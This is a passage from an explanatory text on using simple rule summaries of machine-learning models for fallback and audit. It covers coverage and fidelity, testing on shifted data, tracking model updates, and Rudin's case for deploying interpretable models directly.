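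Tree B is suitable only for an audit, because staff who used it as a fallback would approve the same overdoses as the model. For fallback use, researchers should judge a rule by its accuracy, weighted by the harm each error would cause, rather than by its fidelity to the model.

### Overconfidence and the default answer

A short list of rules gives an answer for every case, which can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose its conditions apply to 800 of 1,000 cases, and it agrees with the model on 792 of them. A default answer handles the other 200 and agrees with the model on 150. The overall fidelity is 94.2%, but it is 99% where a condition applies and 75% where none does. Someone who knows only the overall figure will trust the default answer too much.

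A card can prevent this by reporting coverage, the share of cases to which a specific condition applies, along with fidelity for those cases and for the rest. Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm rewards rules for covering more cases and for agreeing with the model. Their experiments do not test whether people make better decisions when they know a rule's coverage.

Seeing some of the model's decisions may also protect people from overconfidence. In the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, one classifier misclassified 97% of tweets, and faithful explanations did not persuade people to trust it. They could read the tweets and see that its answers were wrong. The law students saw only a model or a summary, without any decisions. An auditor could therefore read a sample of the model's decisions alongside the rule, starting with those where the rule and the model disagree.

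### Cases outside the tested range

The card's default answer could also be "do not use this rule". In the example of 1,000 cases, the rule would then cover 800 with 99% fidelity, and the user would refer the other 200 to someone with more time or expertise. The list of patients for whom the Ottawa Ankle Rules may be unreliable serves a similar purpose.

Such an exit works only if the person can recognize an unfamiliar case. A person can check whether "the patient is under 18" but not whether "the data have changed." When the correlation breaks in the two-feature example, each feature may look normal on its own, and only the combination is unusual. The exit "stop if x₁ and x₂ have different signs" would catch every case in which the summary and the model disagree. If the features became independent, it would apply in half of cases, and the summary would match the model in the other half.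 But this exit has to mention x₂, which the misleading summary leaves out.

Testing on shifted data, meaning cases from a different place or population, can show how far a rule's fidelity extends. Lakkaraju and colleagues built summaries of a neural network from bail records in one state and tested them in another. They compared an existing method, MUSE, with their own, ROPE, which alters the training cases slightly and looks for the rule with the lowest:

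average over cases x of [ maximum over small changes δ of disagreement between rule and model at x + δ ]

| Summary | Fidelity in the first state | Fidelity in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE rules | 75% | 59% |
| ROPE, one set of rules | 64% | 61% |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 82% | 77% |

ROPE's single set of rules dropped less than the MUSE rules between the two states, but it started from a lower score. It was 11 points worse than the MUSE rules in the first state and only two points better in the second. The version with several sets did much better in both states, and results for school and hospital records were similar. But its user must first calculate which of several typical defendants the new one most resembles, based on distance across all the features. That calculation is best done by computer, so the best evidence for this remedy concerns rules that people could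 not easily apply by hand.

### When the model changes

A developer may update a model after someone has distilled a rule from it. Measuring the rule's fidelity again will reveal a large change but can miss a small, harmful one. In the 2021 fairwashing experiments, one formula that made a neural network look fairer than it was matched the network 95% of the time. It also matched three other kinds of model, used as stand-ins for updated versions, 93% to 95% of the time. All the models were trained on the same data, so a real update trained on new data might differ more from the original.

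Suppose a rule matches a model on 98% of 10,000 decisions, and an update to the model changes 30 of those decisions, all about newborns. The rule would still match the model on between 97.7% and 98.3% of the decisions, and a random sample of 200 would miss all 30 changes about 55% of the time. Comparing the new model with a saved copy of the old one on all 10,000 cases would reveal every change, and an auditor could then decide whether to distill a new rule.

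Deriving the rule again is the obvious remedy, but the new rule may differ from the old one much more than the new model does from the old model. Staff would then have to unlearn questions they knew by heart. When Lakkaraju and colleagues added a little noise to artificial data, summaries from ROPE kept their structure 18% to 21% better than those from older methods. This stability should make updates easier for people who use the rule, although the researchers did not test that.

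### Using the simple model itself

Rudin recommends deploying a model that people can read, so that no separate summary is needed. Rudin argues that a summary can't be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful summary would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If a summary is wrong about the model 10% of the time and the reader doesn't know when, the reader can't fully trust the summary or the model.

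Rudin's main example is a three-rule alternative to COMPAS, which an algorithm derived from data. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

1. men aged 18 to 20;
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offenses;
3. anyone with more than three previous offenses.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter 130 items with a 1% chance of a typing error in each, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. The first rule also uses sex. Most of the law students would probably reject that, but at least they could see it and object.

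The two-question bail score supports Rudin's argument because it did almost as well as models with all 64 features. *Faithful to What?* (2025) adds a reason to build a simple model from recorded outcomes instead of distilling one. In several tests, linear formulas that closely matched a neural network predicted outcomes less accurately than the network did, and some did worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data.

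Companies have little reason to adopt such models, because it is hard to charge for three lines that anyone can copy. The argument is also strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of offenses. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes application that needed an unreadable model, but she had worked mainly in areas such as health care, criminal justice and energy. The argument is much less useful to someone overseeing a language model, because researchers may not know of a simple substitute that performs well enough.

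Even where a simple model works, it can fail on unfamiliar cases. A court that used the three rules would need a way to set them aside for defendants who recently arrived from another country, because its records may not include their previous offenses.
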